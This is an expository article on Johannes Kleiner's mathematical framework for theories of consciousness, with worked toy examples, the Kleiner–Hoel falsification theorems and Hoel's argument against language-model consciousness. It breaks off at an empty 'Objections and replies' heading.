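# Johannes Kleiner's Framework for Mathematical Models of Consciousness

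## The 2020 paper, the problem it addresses and the researchers around it

Consciousness science studies how conscious experience relates to the physical world, especially the brain. Conscious experience here means all the impressions, feelings, thoughts and perceptions a subject has at an instant, and a theory of consciousness is a hypothesis about how experience and physical states relate. In *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2020), Johannes Kleiner, a mathematician who had come to the field from theoretical physics, set out what any such theory must contain when expressed mathematically.

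Kleiner's paper gives a framework for theories of consciousness, not a new theory. It sets out the parts that a theory needs and a condition the theory must meet if people cannot compare some aspects of their experience with one another's. Kleiner mostly had adult humans in mind as subjects. AI became a prominent topic for the researchers around the paper only later.

### Access from inside and from outside

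Two people look at a clear sky and call it blue. A physicist could confirm that light of the same wavelength reaches their eyes, and a neuroscientist might find similar groups of neurons active in both brains. Kleiner argued that none of this shows whether the colour looks the same to both of them. Each person can attend to their own experience, while everyone else has to rely on words, button presses and brain scans. Philosophers call this gap between the first-person and third-person perspectives the epistemic asymmetry of consciousness.

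In Kleiner's view, a scientific theory of consciousness has to describe both experience and the physical world, whereas a metaphysical doctrine can concentrate on one and leave the other vague. This requirement applies whatever metaphysical position the theory starts from. A physicalist, who takes physical states to be fundamental, still has to explain which experience goes with which brain state and how it changes from moment to moment. An idealist, who starts from experience, has to explain why the outside world appears as it does. A theory therefore needs at least two kinds of variables, states of experience and physical states, and laws that connect them.

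Someone can accept this demand without believing that experience is something over and above the brain. They might think, for example, that colours seem indescribable only because of how brains route information. Kleiner relies only on the practical limits to what an experimenter can find out about another subject, whatever causes those limits. He therefore calls the framework "operational", like quantum theory in its usual formulation, which also starts from the experimental situation.

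### What existing theories left out

Neuroscientists' two favourite theories of consciousness in 2020 looked very different. One was integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Its algorithm takes a model of a physical system, including the system's present state and dynamical laws, and uses the system's causal structure to calculate which parts are conscious, what they are conscious of, and how conscious they are.

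According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNW), associated with Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Bernard Baars among others, information becomes conscious when a widely connected network makes it available across the brain. Many specialised processors work in parallel, and neurons with long-range connections share the result of one processor at a time with the others.

Both theories start with a physical state and end with an experience. Kleiner objected that theorists had argued carefully for their axioms and metaphysics but had given little argument for the mathematical objects they chose to represent experience.

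In the 2014 version of IIT, which Kleiner discussed, an experience is a collection of "concepts", each consisting of two probability distributions over the system's states and a non-negative number. Some of this is easy to interpret. The number can represent intensity, the distance between two collections can represent how similar two experiences are, and treating an experience as a collection fits the observation that experiences have parts. But Kleiner could not say why the theory uses two probability distributions rather than a point in some simpler space, or whether anything in experience corresponds to them. IIT's algorithm depends on the distributions, so a different choice of object would require a different algorithm and might lead to different predictions.

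GNW has nearly the opposite gap. Its proponents describe a mechanism in terms of brain anatomy and can make some specific predictions from it, but the content of the workspace is a state of some set of neurons. How that state relates to what the subject experiences remains open. Kleiner sketched a formal version of the theory in the 2020 paper, but he called the attempt very preliminary and did not resolve this question.

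Philosophers have long held that some aspects of experience are ineffable, private or beyond the reach of language and thought. A second complaint was that almost none of the formal theories took this into account. Kleiner found that these aspects all pose the same problem for experimenters, who have no reasonable method for establishing whether two subjects have the same one. Kleiner calls such aspects non-collatable. Suppose a researcher proposes that a certain neural activity occurs whenever people experience green. The researcher is assuming that "green" refers to the same experience in each person, which nobody can check. Much of the framework's mathematics exists to deal with this ambiguity. It treats the elements of an experience space as labels and identifies what stays the same when they are relabelled.

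Kleiner has since made the case for mathematics more cautiously. In *Mathematical Approaches in the Scientific Study of Consciousness* (2024), he granted that most theories of consciousness are not mathematical, that the science makes good progress anyway, and that exactness can easily stifle a young research programme. He also gave the best reason for wanting some discipline. He cited a count of at least 39 scientific theories of consciousness in the field's journals, and attributed much of the variety to the lack of any real constraint on proposing one. A researcher can pick nearly any property of the brain, conjecture that it is related to consciousness, and call the result a theory. Requiring researchers to justify their mathematics would make some of these proposals harder to write, though it would not reduce the field to a single theory.

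The 2020 paper left the problem unsettled, and Kleiner returned to it with a co-author in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023). They proposed a general method for identifying structures of experience, which they hoped would give the field a common formal language.

### A form for theories, with no law of its own

Kleiner compares the framework to Lagrangian mechanics, a way of writing down theories in physics. A physicist who wants to describe a particle moving along a line chooses a function L, usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

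L = ½mv² − V(x)

A general rule, the Euler–Lagrange equation, then turns L into an equation of motion, in this case

ma = −dV/dx

The same equation describes a falling stone when V = mgx and a weight on a spring when V = ½kx². It does not determine which V is right for a given particle, so that has to come from experiment or from some further theory.

Kleiner's framework has the same generality. It has places for states of experience, physical states, and laws that determine how states can change over time, and the theorist supplies the content. Kleiner tried the framework on four existing proposals, including IIT, the sketch of GNW, and an idealist theory by Donald Hoffman and Chetan Prakash in which the world consists entirely of interacting conscious agents. Such different theories can share this form, which is some evidence that it is neutral between them.

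The analogy makes consciousness science look a little more advanced than it is, because Lagrangian mechanics reorganised laws that already worked, while Kleiner's framework organises candidate theories. Kleiner made much the same point in 2024, saying that the field has nothing like Newtonian mechanics to guide the building of theories and that the existing theories are more like examples.

The framework also does not determine whether any particular system, such as a language model, is conscious. A theory formulated within it might, but the reliability of that answer would depend on the theory. Every experiment on consciousness begins with a choice of subjects whom the experimenters take to be conscious, and Kleiner treats that choice as a starting point that researchers may revise later.

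### How the paper came about

Kleiner's background helps to explain the choice of comparison. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project, Kleiner received a doctorate from Regensburg in 2017 under Felix Finster, with a dissertation titled *Dynamics of Causal Fermion Systems*. The project lists the dissertation under the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics behind Lagrangian mechanics. Kleiner then held a postdoctoral position in theoretical physics at Hannover. According to the Pari Center's biography, Kleiner began a second doctorate in Munich in 2020, on the mathematics of consciousness, and has also held a post at the University of Bamberg's Institute for Psychology since 2023.

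The first version of the paper, Kleiner (2019), appeared as a preprint on 7 July 2019. That September, Kleiner presented the ideas at the first Models of Consciousness conference, at the University of Oxford. In the abstract of the talk, *On the Mathematical Basis of Models of Consciousness* (2019), Kleiner already stated the central question, which is what mathematical structure one should use to describe experience "in any formal theory". A revised preprint followed in April 2020, and the journal *Entropy* published the paper on 30 May.

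The conference also led to a special issue of *Entropy*, *Models of Consciousness*, with Kleiner as one of five guest editors. The call for papers strongly encouraged authors to explain why they had chosen a specific mathematical structure, and ruled out submissions that "merely gesture at some general mathematical structure". Kleiner had made a similar complaint in his paper.

### The conferences, the association and Bamberg

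The Oxford meeting became a series. PhilEvents' *Models of Consciousness 6* (2025) lists the later meetings: online in 2021, Stanford in 2022, Oxford in 2023, Bamberg in 2024, and Sapporo from 30 September to 4 October 2025. The seventh was in Copenhagen in October 2026.

The Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science, whose constitution dates from January 2021, backs the series. Its stated aims are to connect researchers, to support "open-minded, unprejudiced, and non-dogmatic" work, and to raise money for the field. It had over 150 researchers in 2023 and more than 200 by 2024. They share a liking for formal methods but not a theory, so the association's existence is not evidence for any one account of consciousness. The programme of *Models of Consciousness 2022* (2022), the Stanford meeting, lists Tononi on the same afternoon as the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum,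 who have their own computational model of consciousness. Hoffman spoke two days later. Another speaker, the Oxford mathematician Kobi Kremnitzer, presented joint work with Kleiner on theories in which consciousness affects the physical world through the collapse of quantum states.

The Bamberg Mathematical Consciousness Science Initiative (BAMΞ) aims to give the field an institutional home. It organises research in "sprints", each a series of workshops, talks and research visits on one open question. Its founders say that mathematical consciousness science relates to consciousness science as theoretical physics relates to physics. The comparison describes their ambition fairly, but consciousness science lacks the many confirmed theories that theoretical physicists can work with.

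### How AI came onto the agenda

In September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, the Stanford meeting included a morning on consciousness and AI. Guests from foundations and Silicon Valley were invited to join.

On 26 April 2023 the association published an open letter, *The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research*. According to BAMΞ, Lenore Blum, Kleiner, Jonathan Mason and Robin Lorenz initiated it. Its signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the neuroscientists Karl Friston and Anil Seth. The letter asked the tech sector, scientists and society at large to speed up research on consciousness, particularly the development of mathematical tools that apply to artificial systems as well as to brains. It took no position on a pause in training the largest AI systems, which another open letter had called for a month earlier.

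The letter's claims that conscious AI would raise moral and legal questions, and that nobody had a reliable way to tell whether a system was conscious, are hard to dispute. But it gives little support for its claim that AI systems would probably gain a new range of capabilities if they became conscious, noting only that AI systems had surprised people before. Many signatories stood to benefit from more funding for consciousness research. They may still be right that the funding was needed, but the letter is better evidence of what these researchers wanted than of how close conscious AI was.

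Five months later, three of the association's officers sent a paper to the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The paper's conclusion, which the association published, is more careful: scientists do not know whether conscious AI systems exist or will exist, and research should establish where the boundary between conscious and unconscious systems lies.

In the 2024 overview, Kleiner gave a reason for mathematicians in particular to study consciousness. The argument relies on universality, the requirement that a theory of consciousness should apply to any dynamical system, whether brain, computer or hurricane, which Ryota Kanai and Ippei Fujisawa had proposed. Descriptions of language models are already mathematical, so a theory that covers both them and brains will almost certainly have to be mathematical too. Kleiner also reported the obvious objection that nobody expects a theory of human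 memory to hold for computers, so there is no reason to expect this of a theory of consciousness. Kleiner called this a fair point, and the argument doesn't answer it, because it shows only that a universal theory would need mathematics, not that such a theory exists.

By 2026 the topic had a regular place. The organisers of the Copenhagen conference, held from 12 to 16 October, made "AI, LLMs, and consciousness science" one of four core themes (LLMs are large language models). In an announcement written before the conference, the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science's *Models of Consciousness 2026* (2026), they cited the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics as an inspiration and promised joint work towards a consensus on methods and concepts. In early December, PhilEvents' public listing, *Models of Consciousness 7*, still gave no details of the talks or of any agreement.

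BAMΞ opened a sprint on artificial consciousness in June 2026. Its description of the sprint, *AI Consciousness Sprint*, notes that AI systems are mathematical systems, defined by formal structures down to machine code, and suggests that rigorous answers about them might therefore require mathematics. This is convincing for the third-person side, because engineers can write out the state of a language model exactly, which no neuroscientist can do for a brain. It helps less on the first-person side, where the open question is whether a model's reports about itself reflect any experience at all.

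BAMΞ posted the description while it was still planning the sprint's activities, and has published research questions there but no findings. Some concern tests, such as whether an empirical procedure could show if an AI system can have experiences. Others concern computation, such as whether the kind Alan Turing defined could support consciousness. BAMΞ also asks whether the existing theories, and the evidence for them, are rigorous and detailed enough to be applied to AI.

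## How to write a theory of consciousness in the framework

A theorist using the framework starts with a group of subjects and works in a fixed order towards a set of laws. A toy theory with four experiences and four brain states illustrates every step from the third onwards and is small enough to check by hand.

### Choosing the subjects

Kleiner uses C for the class of subjects whom experimenters take to be conscious, and deliberately leaves it undefined. All the evidence for a theory and all its tests come from members of C. He generally assumes that C contains adult humans, because the later steps rely on general statements about how subjects' experience seems to them, and researchers have few ways to establish such statements for anyone else.

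An AI system therefore starts outside C unless researchers have an independent reason to include it. Fluent answers would not be a good reason, because a language model can sort colour words by similarity, but its answers are reports of experience only if it has experiences. The form of the answers does not rule them out, since Kleiner accepts button presses and other behavioural signs as reports. A theory built on human evidence might later imply that other systems have experiences, and researchers could then add them to C. That would be an extrapolation, because tests on humans can support the theory in general without testing what it implies about machines.

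### Separating what people can compare from what they cannot

The next step is to sort the aspects of experience, meaning its parts, properties or features, by whether researchers can compare them between subjects. Kleiner calls the comparable aspects collatable and the rest non-collatable. He counts colour as non-collatable because nobody has a way to assign a truth value to "my green is the same as your green". He defines qualia as the non-collatable aspects.

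Kleiner rejects the physicalist reply that a good enough neuroscience will one day settle the matter for experiences of awe. He argues that researchers must be able to agree on when an aspect is present before they can infer or test a theory about it, so the theory cannot provide that agreement. This seems right for a theory whose only evidence concerns awe, but it is less clear for a theory that is supported by evidence about collatable aspects and then applied to awe.

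Relations between qualia are easier to study than the qualia themselves. People who cannot compare their reds can still agree that red looks more like orange than like green. Fleming and Shea (2024) discuss the "quality space hypothesis", which builds on the same observation, that people experience each sensory state in relation to other possible ones. They cite recent findings that similarities between patterns of neural activity can explain which experiences seem alike.

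### Building the space of labels

The experience space E consists of labels and the relations that subjects can compare. Kleiner needs two assumptions to build it. The first is that people recognise experiences they have had before, as when someone finds that an artificial strawberry flavour tastes just like the fruit. Without this, nobody could use a label twice. The second is that some relations between qualia, such as similarity and intensity, are collatable even though the qualia themselves are not.

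Every subject uses the same set of labels, gives different aspects different labels, and uses the same label when an aspect recurs. Subjects also choose their labels so that the relations between the labels match the relations they experience. The elements of E are therefore names, not experiences. Using a space of experiences instead would assume that everyone knows which experience each point refers to.

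In the toy theory the labels are a, b, c and d. Subjects agree that they form a line, with each experience similar to its immediate neighbours and to no others:

a – b – c – d

Real experience spaces would be much richer. In one of Kleiner's examples, subjects can combine qualia, make them more or less intense, and rate the similarity of any two with a number. Enough assumptions of this kind turn E into a Hilbert space, the sort of vector space that physicists use in quantum mechanics. He admits that several of the assumptions are doubtful and accepts them to get a clear example. One implies that doubling the intensity of a quale exactly doubles its similarity to any other, which nobody has established.

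### Finding the relabellings

Suppose one person uses a for the experience that another person calls d, b for what the other calls c, and so on along the line. Their statements about which experiences are similar would still agree, so comparing those statements would not reveal the difference. To find the extent of this ambiguity, the theorist looks for every relabelling that preserves all the relations in E. These relabellings form the automorphism group, Aut(E).

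If the four labels had no relations, all 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rearrangements would be allowed. The similarity relation leaves only two, the identity and the reversal. Labels a and d have one neighbour each, while b and c have two, so a relabelling must send a to itself or to d. If a goes to itself, so must its only neighbour b, and then c and d, which gives the identity. If a goes to d, then b must go to c, c to b, and d to a, which gives the reversal.

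Labels that a relabelling can exchange form a class. Here the classes are {a, d} and {b, c}. Researchers can establish that a subject has an experience at one end of the line, but not which end. In a line of five labels, reversal would leave the middle label in place, so it would form its own class. Researchers could then identify the middle experience in everyone, although it is a quale like the others. Kleiner considers this one of the benefits of mathematics, since the structure of E can make some private aspects of experience accessible to ordinary methods.

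A richer space does not necessarily let researchers establish more about a single quale. In the Hilbert space example, the relabellings are the unitary operators, which include rotations that carry any quale to any other of the same intensity. Each class therefore contains all qualia of one intensity, so the only thing researchers can establish about a single quale is its intensity.

### Adding physical states and laws

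A theory also needs a physical side. The physical state space P comes from an existing physical theory, for instance a theory of neural activity. Kleiner combines it with one copy of E for each of the n subjects:

E × E × … × E × P

A history assigns a point in this combined space to every moment. The theory's laws select some of the conceivable histories as its solutions. Time can be continuous or discrete, and the laws can be equations or something less conventional. Kleiner calls a theory with these ingredients a "pre-model" of consciousness because it does not yet reflect the special difficulties of studying experience.

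The laws may leave the physical histories exactly as the physical theory has them, in which case the theory has closure of the physical, or they may change them. The toy theory has one subject and leaves them alone. Its physical states are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and they produce the experiences a, b, c and d in that order. Two possible laws for how the brain moves from one state to the next are enough to show the difference that the last step makes:

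| Law | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | to 2 | to 1 | to 4 | to 3 |
| One-way | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | stays at 4 |

Under the alternating law, a subject who starts in state 1 has the history

(a,1), (b,2), (a,1), (b,2), …

Under the one-way law, the same start leads to

(a,1), (b,2), (c,3), (d,4), (d,4), …

### Checking the symmetry

Names for private experiences are arbitrary, so Kleiner argues that renaming them must not turn a history the theory allows into one it forbids. Similarly, the choice of coordinates in general relativity must not affect what the theory allows.

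The check starts with any solution and any relabelling s from Aut(E). If there are several subjects, each may relabel independently. The theorist may also pair the relabelling with a change of the physical states, from p to p′. The pairing has to be consistent, so that doing two relabellings in succession changes the physical states in the same way as doing the combined one. The theory passes if some consistent pairing satisfies the following condition for every solution and every s:

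if (e, p) is a solution, then (s(e), p′) is a solution.

The theory then has a symmetry group made up of one copy of Aut(E) for each subject. Kleiner calls a pre-model with this symmetry a model of consciousness.

For the toy theory only the reversal needs checking, since the identity changes nothing. A natural partner for it is the swap that exchanges physical states 1 and 4, and 2 and 3. Applied to the alternating history above, the two changes give

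(d,4), (c,3), (d,4), (c,3), …

This is what the alternating law prescribes for a subject who starts in state 4. The histories that start in 2 and 3 turn into each other in the same way, so the alternating law passes. It would fail if the physical states stayed the same, because the reversed history would then begin with (d,1), but state 1 produces a.

The one-way law is not symmetric under reversal, whatever happens to the physical states. Reversal turns the law's longest run of experiences into d, c, b, a, a, …, but under this law a subject who has experience d keeps it forever, so no solution begins with d and continues with c.

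### What the theory adds to reports

Kleiner thinks that the freedom to choose a matching physical change lets a theory go further than ordinary methods. A researcher using ordinary methods first forms the classes and then looks for the brain states that go with them. States 1 and 4 then both go with {a, d}, and states 2 and 3 with {b, c}, which leaves open whether 1 and 4 come with the same experience. A theorist using the framework first relates individual labels to physical states and then imposes the symmetry. With the alternating law, state 1 goes with a and state 4 with d, so the same subject would have different experiences in the two states, however the labels are renamed.

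The symmetry check excludes one rival theory, in which 1 and 4 both produce a, while 2 and 3 both produce b. Its description in terms of classes is the same as before. But reversing a history made of a and b gives one made of d and c, which no solution of the rival theory contains, so the theory fails the check.

The gain is smaller than it looks, however. To build E, experimenters must have asked subjects to compare b with c, so they had some way of moving a subject between the two halves of the line. If they moved a subject from state 1 to state 4, and the subject remembered the earlier experience, the subject could report that the experience had changed. Reports can include such comparisons even though classes of single labels leave them out, so the theory has an advantage only where no subject can make the comparison. It also gives no way to find out whether one person's experience in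 state 1 is the same as another's.

### Does the symmetry argument demand too much?

An obvious response to the failure of the one-way law is to rewrite the map from physical states to experiences whenever the labels change. Kleiner does not discuss this response. After the labels are reversed, states 1, 2, 3 and 4 would produce the experiences labelled d, c, b and a. The brain would still go from 1 to 4 and stay there, and the subject would have the same experiences under new names.

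Physicists routinely rewrite a law when they change coordinates. The force of a spring is F = −kx if x is the distance from its resting position. If the ruler is moved so that the resting position reads 10 centimetres, the law becomes F = −k(x − 10). Both formulas describe the same spring, so the change doesn't mean the original law was defective.

One could defend the symmetry condition by pointing out that physicists can all see where the spring comes to rest, whereas nobody can show anyone else which experience the label "a" stands for. A second subject might use the labels in reverse and say "d" in state 1. A theory with one fixed map for everybody would wrongly predict that this person says "a".

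But the alternating law, with the same fixed map, is also wrong about this person. It passed the check only because the reversal came with a swap of physical states. Experimenters can tell state 1 from state 4, and a subject's choice of words does not move their brain from one to the other. Of the two laws, only the alternating law stays the same when the line is reversed, and this difference is about how the brain changes, not about names.

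The theorist can satisfy the formal condition by counting both labellings as solutions. Under the one-way law, the physical history 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, … may then come with either a, b, c, d, d, … or d, c, b, a, a, … The condition holds because reversal exchanges these two solutions and leaves the physical states unchanged. Any pre-model can be made to satisfy the condition in this way if the theorist adds every relabelled version of every solution. So the condition excludes no physical law by itself, only some combinations of a physical law with a fixed label for each state.

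The enlarged theory still implies that the subject's experience changes between state 1 and state 4, but it no longer determines which of a and d goes with state 1. Whether that is a loss depends on what a theory of consciousness is for. Kleiner holds that there is a fact, for the subject, about which experience in a class they are having, and that it is an open scientific question why they have that one. Anyone who agrees will want a theory with fixed labels and has a reason to care about matching physical symmetries. The argument from arbitrary names supports only the weaker demand that relabelled solutions should also count as solutions.

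### Which structures belong to experience

These results all depend on the relations that the theorist put into E. If someone adds an order to the toy example, with a before b, b before c, and c before d, reversal no longer preserves all the relations. Only the identity does, so each label is in a class of its own and the ambiguity disappears. A theorist could make any private experience look public by writing down an order like this, so something has to determine which relations are really there.

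Kleiner and Tim Ludwig took up this question in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* They found that recent work had required, explicitly or implicitly, that a structure's elements correspond to aspects of experience and that the structure satisfy its own axioms. The invented order easily meets both requirements.

They raised three problems for this condition. It allows incompatible structures on the same set of experiences, because mathematicians can put many structures on any set. It also allows arbitrary redefinitions. For example, if one measure of distance between colours qualifies, so does that measure multiplied by any positive number. Finally, a theorist can satisfy the condition without looking at experience, beyond choosing some set of aspects.

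Kleiner and Ludwig kept the old condition as a necessary one and added a requirement. For every relation or function in the structure, experience must contain a corresponding aspect, which changes in exactly those cases where the relation or function breaks down. They test this by considering variations, which are changes from one experience to another. (In their paper E stands for a set of experiences, not labels.)

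Kleiner and Ludwig's simplest example uses three colour chips, one of them a reference. A viewer experiences the left chip's colour as less similar to the reference than the right chip's. If someone swaps the coatings of the left and right chips, the order is reversed, and the viewer no longer experiences the left chip as the less similar one. If new coatings keep the order, that experience remains. They show that a variation changes this experience if and only if it changes the order, so relative similarity qualifies as a structure of experience. They had to assume that "less similar" is transitive (if x is less similar to the reference than y, and y less than z, then x is less similar than z), which they regard as an empirical matter.

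Under the new requirement, a single aspect of experience cannot correspond to two incompatible structures on the same set. Some variation preserves one structure and breaks the other, so the aspect would have to both change and stay the same under that variation.

In the 2023 preprint, Kleiner and Ludwig argued that experience has no metric structure, meaning no numerical distances like those researchers routinely use to map colours. They reasoned that real numbers are elaborate mathematical constructions that do not seem to correspond to anything in experience. They also doubted that anyone experiences two colours as being a particular whole number of steps apart. The version published in 2024 does not include this example. If the argument is right, distances can still be useful for calculation, but a theorist should be wary of drawing conclusions about experience from them. The Hilbert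 space example, which uses numerical similarities, would also need a new justification.

The revised account makes it harder to invent structure, but it relies more on introspection. Kleiner and Ludwig decided whether people experience colours as a number of steps apart by considering what experience is like, and another careful observer might disagree. In the toy example, similarity between neighbours would probably qualify, since people experience some colours as alike. The order from a to d would qualify only if subjects experienced a direction along the line, for instance because each experience was more intense than the one before. If they did, and could compare that direction with one another, the order would belong in E and the reversal would no longer count as a relabelling.

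## Testing theories that leave physics unchanged, and what follows for language models

IIT and GNW both attach experiences to physical states, as the toy theory does, without changing the physics. Near the end of the 2020 paper, Kleiner formulated both theories in the framework. This clarifies what account of experience each one gives and points to a difficulty in testing them, which later became the basis of an argument that language models are not conscious.

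### IIT as a map from physics to experience

In the 2014 version of IIT, each concept in an experience describes part of a conscious subsystem. Its two probability distributions cover that part's possible causes and possible effects, and its number measures how far the part resists division into independent pieces. If D is the set of probability distributions over the subsystem's states, a concept is a point in

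D × D × [0, ∞)

and an experience with n concepts is a point in the product of n copies of this space. The algorithm determines n, which varies between subsystems. It also returns a separate number, Φ, for the quantity of experience.

Kleiner treats the product as IIT's experience space. Any measure of distance between probability distributions gives this space a measure of similarity, because the theorist can add up the differences. Suppose two experiences have one concept each. If their cause distributions are 0.2 apart, their effect distributions are 0.1 apart, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.8, the experiences are 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6 apart. Kleiner leaves the choice of distance open, although it can change which experiences count as most alike. The doubts that Kleiner and Ludwig later raised about numerical distances in experience apply to every choice.

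This makes IIT a pre-model. Kleiner adds the symmetry under relabelling by swapping physical states. If a relabelling turns the experience of state p₁ into that of state p₂, the swap takes p₁ to p₂. He concludes that IIT with this symmetry is a model of consciousness in the technical sense. But his general recipe also requires the swapped states to form a history that the physics allows, and he does not check this for IIT. The one-way law in the toy example shows that this requirement can fail.

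Larissa Albantakis and colleagues published IIT 4.0 in 2023. It uses a different measure of information and replaces concepts with "distinctions", each of which specifies one cause state and one effect state instead of two whole distributions. The relations between distinctions are now also part of the experience. Kleiner's formula therefore no longer describes the current theory, and anyone applying the framework to it would have to work out the space and its relabellings again. The theory still maps a physical description to a structured experience.

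### GNW and its missing experience space

Kleiner had to supply the formal model for GNW himself. He represents the brain as a network of components with directed connections and rules for updating each component's state. He then proposes two provisional conditions for consciousness.

One condition concerns wiring. The network must contain a set of processors and a separate workspace. Within a processor, every component connects to every other, while connections between processors run only forwards. The workspace has connections to and from every processor. The other condition is that, at any time, the workspace must represent the stable activity pattern of just one processor. If both conditions hold, the system is conscious of whatever object or event that pattern stands for.

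These conditions do not specify how a workspace state relates to an experience. Kleiner suggested that a theory by Jonathan Mason might help to specify this relation. Mason looks for the relations between a system's components, and between their possible states, that best fit the probabilities of the system's overall states. He proposes that these relations give experience its structure. This works fairly well for pictures, where the components are pixels and their states are colours. Kleiner found it less clear why relations between neurons' states should explain why blue looks more like turquoise than like red.

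### Closure of the physical

To check a theory for closure of the physical, delete the experiences from all its solutions and compare what remains with the histories that the underlying physical theory allows. The two sets must be equal. Kleiner writes this as

𝒟|ₚ = 𝒟ₚ

where 𝒟|ₚ is the set of histories left after the deletion and 𝒟ₚ is the set of solutions of the physical theory. In the toy theory with the alternating law, deleting the labels from (a,1), (b,2), (a,1), … leaves 1, 2, 1, …, which is what the brain would have done anyway.

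IIT satisfies the definition because its algorithm takes the physical history as given and adds an experience to each state. Kleiner's sketch of GNW does too, because its update rules determine what the neurons do without reference to consciousness.

If a theory of consciousness leaves physics unchanged, then physics alone determines brain scans and spoken reports, since both are physical events. Kleiner asked what anyone could then learn about consciousness from them. This worry is behind his later argument that consciousness can be measured only if it makes a physical difference.

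### Comparing predictions with reports

*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2021) formalised the usual way of testing theories of consciousness. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist who worked on IIT as Tononi's doctoral student.

An experiment produces a dataset o with two parts. The experimenter infers the subject's experience from the report data, such as speech, button presses, or eye movements that researchers have previously matched to reports. The theory predicts the experience from the internal data, such as a brain scan. A prediction may leave several experiences open. The dataset counts against the theory if the inferred experience is not among them:

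inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

If a theory predicts from a scan that someone is seeing a dog, but the person reports seeing a cat, either the prediction or the inference from the report is wrong.

Kleiner and Hoel contrast this with temperature. A physicist can measure the motion of a gas's molecules and separately read a thermometer, which responds to the temperature. Consciousness researchers have no such instrument, and they usually assume that the subject's physical state determines both the scan and the report.

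### Unfolding a recurrent network

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a network receives three inputs in turn, each either a flash (1) or no flash (0), and outputs whether the number of flashes was odd or even. A recurrent network can store the running answer in a loop of units, as a value that starts at 0 and switches between 0 and 1 at every flash. For the sequence 1, 0, 1, the stored value is 1, then 1, then 0, so the network outputs "even".

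An engineer can unfold the loop into three stages in a row, one for each moment. The first and second stages each pass on 1, and the third changes it to 0 and outputs "even". The two networks give the same output for all eight possible sequences. But signals in the unfolded network only move forwards. IIT assigns no integrated information to a feedforward network like this, though it can assign some to a recurrent one.

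Nobody would infer experience from a report about flashes, but in 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that recurrent networks with much more impressive behaviour can also be unfolded into feedforward networks with the same outputs. An experimenter who relies on outputs must draw the same conclusion about a recurrent network and its unfolded version. Whether the conclusion is that both are conscious or that neither is, it contradicts IIT, which holds that only the recurrent network is conscious.

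### Two theorems about testing

Kleiner and Hoel found that the problem is not specific to IIT. Their first theorem concerns theories that are minimally informative, meaning that for every dataset there is another for which the theory makes an entirely different prediction. Inference and prediction data are independent if, for any report and any two sets of internal data, some change to the physical system replaces one set with the other and leaves the report the same. The theorem is:

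*If inference and prediction data are independent, then either every inference is wrong or the theory is already falsified.*

The proof starts with any report and the internal data that came with it. Some other internal data would lead to an incompatible prediction, and independence means there is a system with those data and the same report. The same report gives the same inference, so at least one of the two predictions does not match it. Since this works for every report, a single correct inference is enough to falsify the theory.

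The obvious way out is to base predictions on reports. Inference and prediction data are strictly dependent if the report determines the internal data in every conceivable dataset, including those that never occur. The second theorem is:

*If a theory implies strict dependence, it is either already falsified or empirically unfalsifiable.*

Under strict dependence, the theorist could have listed every pairing of prediction and report that an experiment can produce before running it, so running it adds nothing. Behaviourism is the clearest case, because if acting as though one is in pain is the same as being in pain, no behaviour could show that the theory is wrong.

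The result for GNW depends on how a theorist states the theory. Kleiner's version requires particular wiring, so a system with different wiring and the same outputs would create a mismatch. Kleiner and Hoel think GNW might instead be strictly dependent if being in the workspace just means being available for report. The theorems do not cover cases where the data depend on each other only partially.

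An experimenter could also refuse to count the unfolded network's reports. Kleiner and Hoel reply that accepting reports only from humans would mean that nothing an octopus or a machine does carries any information about its experience. They add that brain stimulation might produce substitutions within a human brain. The reply about animals works against a total ban on nonhuman reports, but an experimenter could instead give a report more weight when the system producing it works like a human brain. Kleiner's 2020 framework suggests this approach, since all its evidence comes from the class C of subjects whom researchers already take to be conscious, and an unfolded network does not obviously belong to C.

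### Hoel's argument about language models

Hoel (2025) applied these theorems to AI in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*. He posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it twice in January 2026. Kleiner gave feedback but is not an author. The latest version, Hoel (2026), concerns a "baseline" model, such as the original GPT-4, whose weights stay fixed after deployment.

Hoel considers several substitutes that would give the same outputs as the model. One is a very wide neural network with a single hidden layer, which can approximate the model's outputs to any desired accuracy. Another is a lookup table, which lists every possible input with its output. A third is the shortest program that computes the same function, which Hoel uses to extend the problem to theories about computation. Such a theory either treats this program differently from the original, which creates a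 mismatch, or treats all programs for the function alike, which makes the original program irrelevant to it.

Hoel's argument depends mostly on the lookup table. The table has no dynamics and no internal flow of information, so he argues that a theory could imply it is conscious only on the basis of its outputs. Such a theory would be strictly dependent, which he calls trivial. He assumes that trivial theories are false and concludes that the table is not conscious.

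The "proximity argument" then follows a chain from the table to the single-layer network to the language model. A non-trivial theory on which the model is conscious must rely on some property that the table lacks. The closer a system is to something non-conscious, the fewer such properties there are, and here the few candidates include the extra layers and the compression of the table into fewer units. Hoel rules out all of them at once, because any property that changes along the chain while the outputs stay the same creates a mismatch. The proof therefore depends on the substitutions, and proximity only makes the conclusion more plausible.

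A lookup table might, in principle, substitute for a human brain too, so Hoel needs a theory that still works for people. Such a theory must meet a condition he calls "lenient dependency": its predictions must not depend strictly on reports, and substitutions must not falsify it wholesale. His candidate is a theory based on continual learning. A static table always gives the same answer to the same question, so an experimenter could expose it by teaching it something and asking again. The learning must also be happening whenever the theory predicts consciousness, because a static table could otherwise replace the brain during periods without learning.

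Hoel's proof that such a theory is not strictly dependent uses latent learning, which changes a system before it changes the system's behavior. Two systems can then behave identically while the theory makes different predictions about them. This kind of mismatch also counts against other theories. Hoel can accept it because he does not treat every occasional mismatch as a falsification, and because hidden learning may show up in later tests, but defenders of other theories could make a similar argument.

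### Objections and replies

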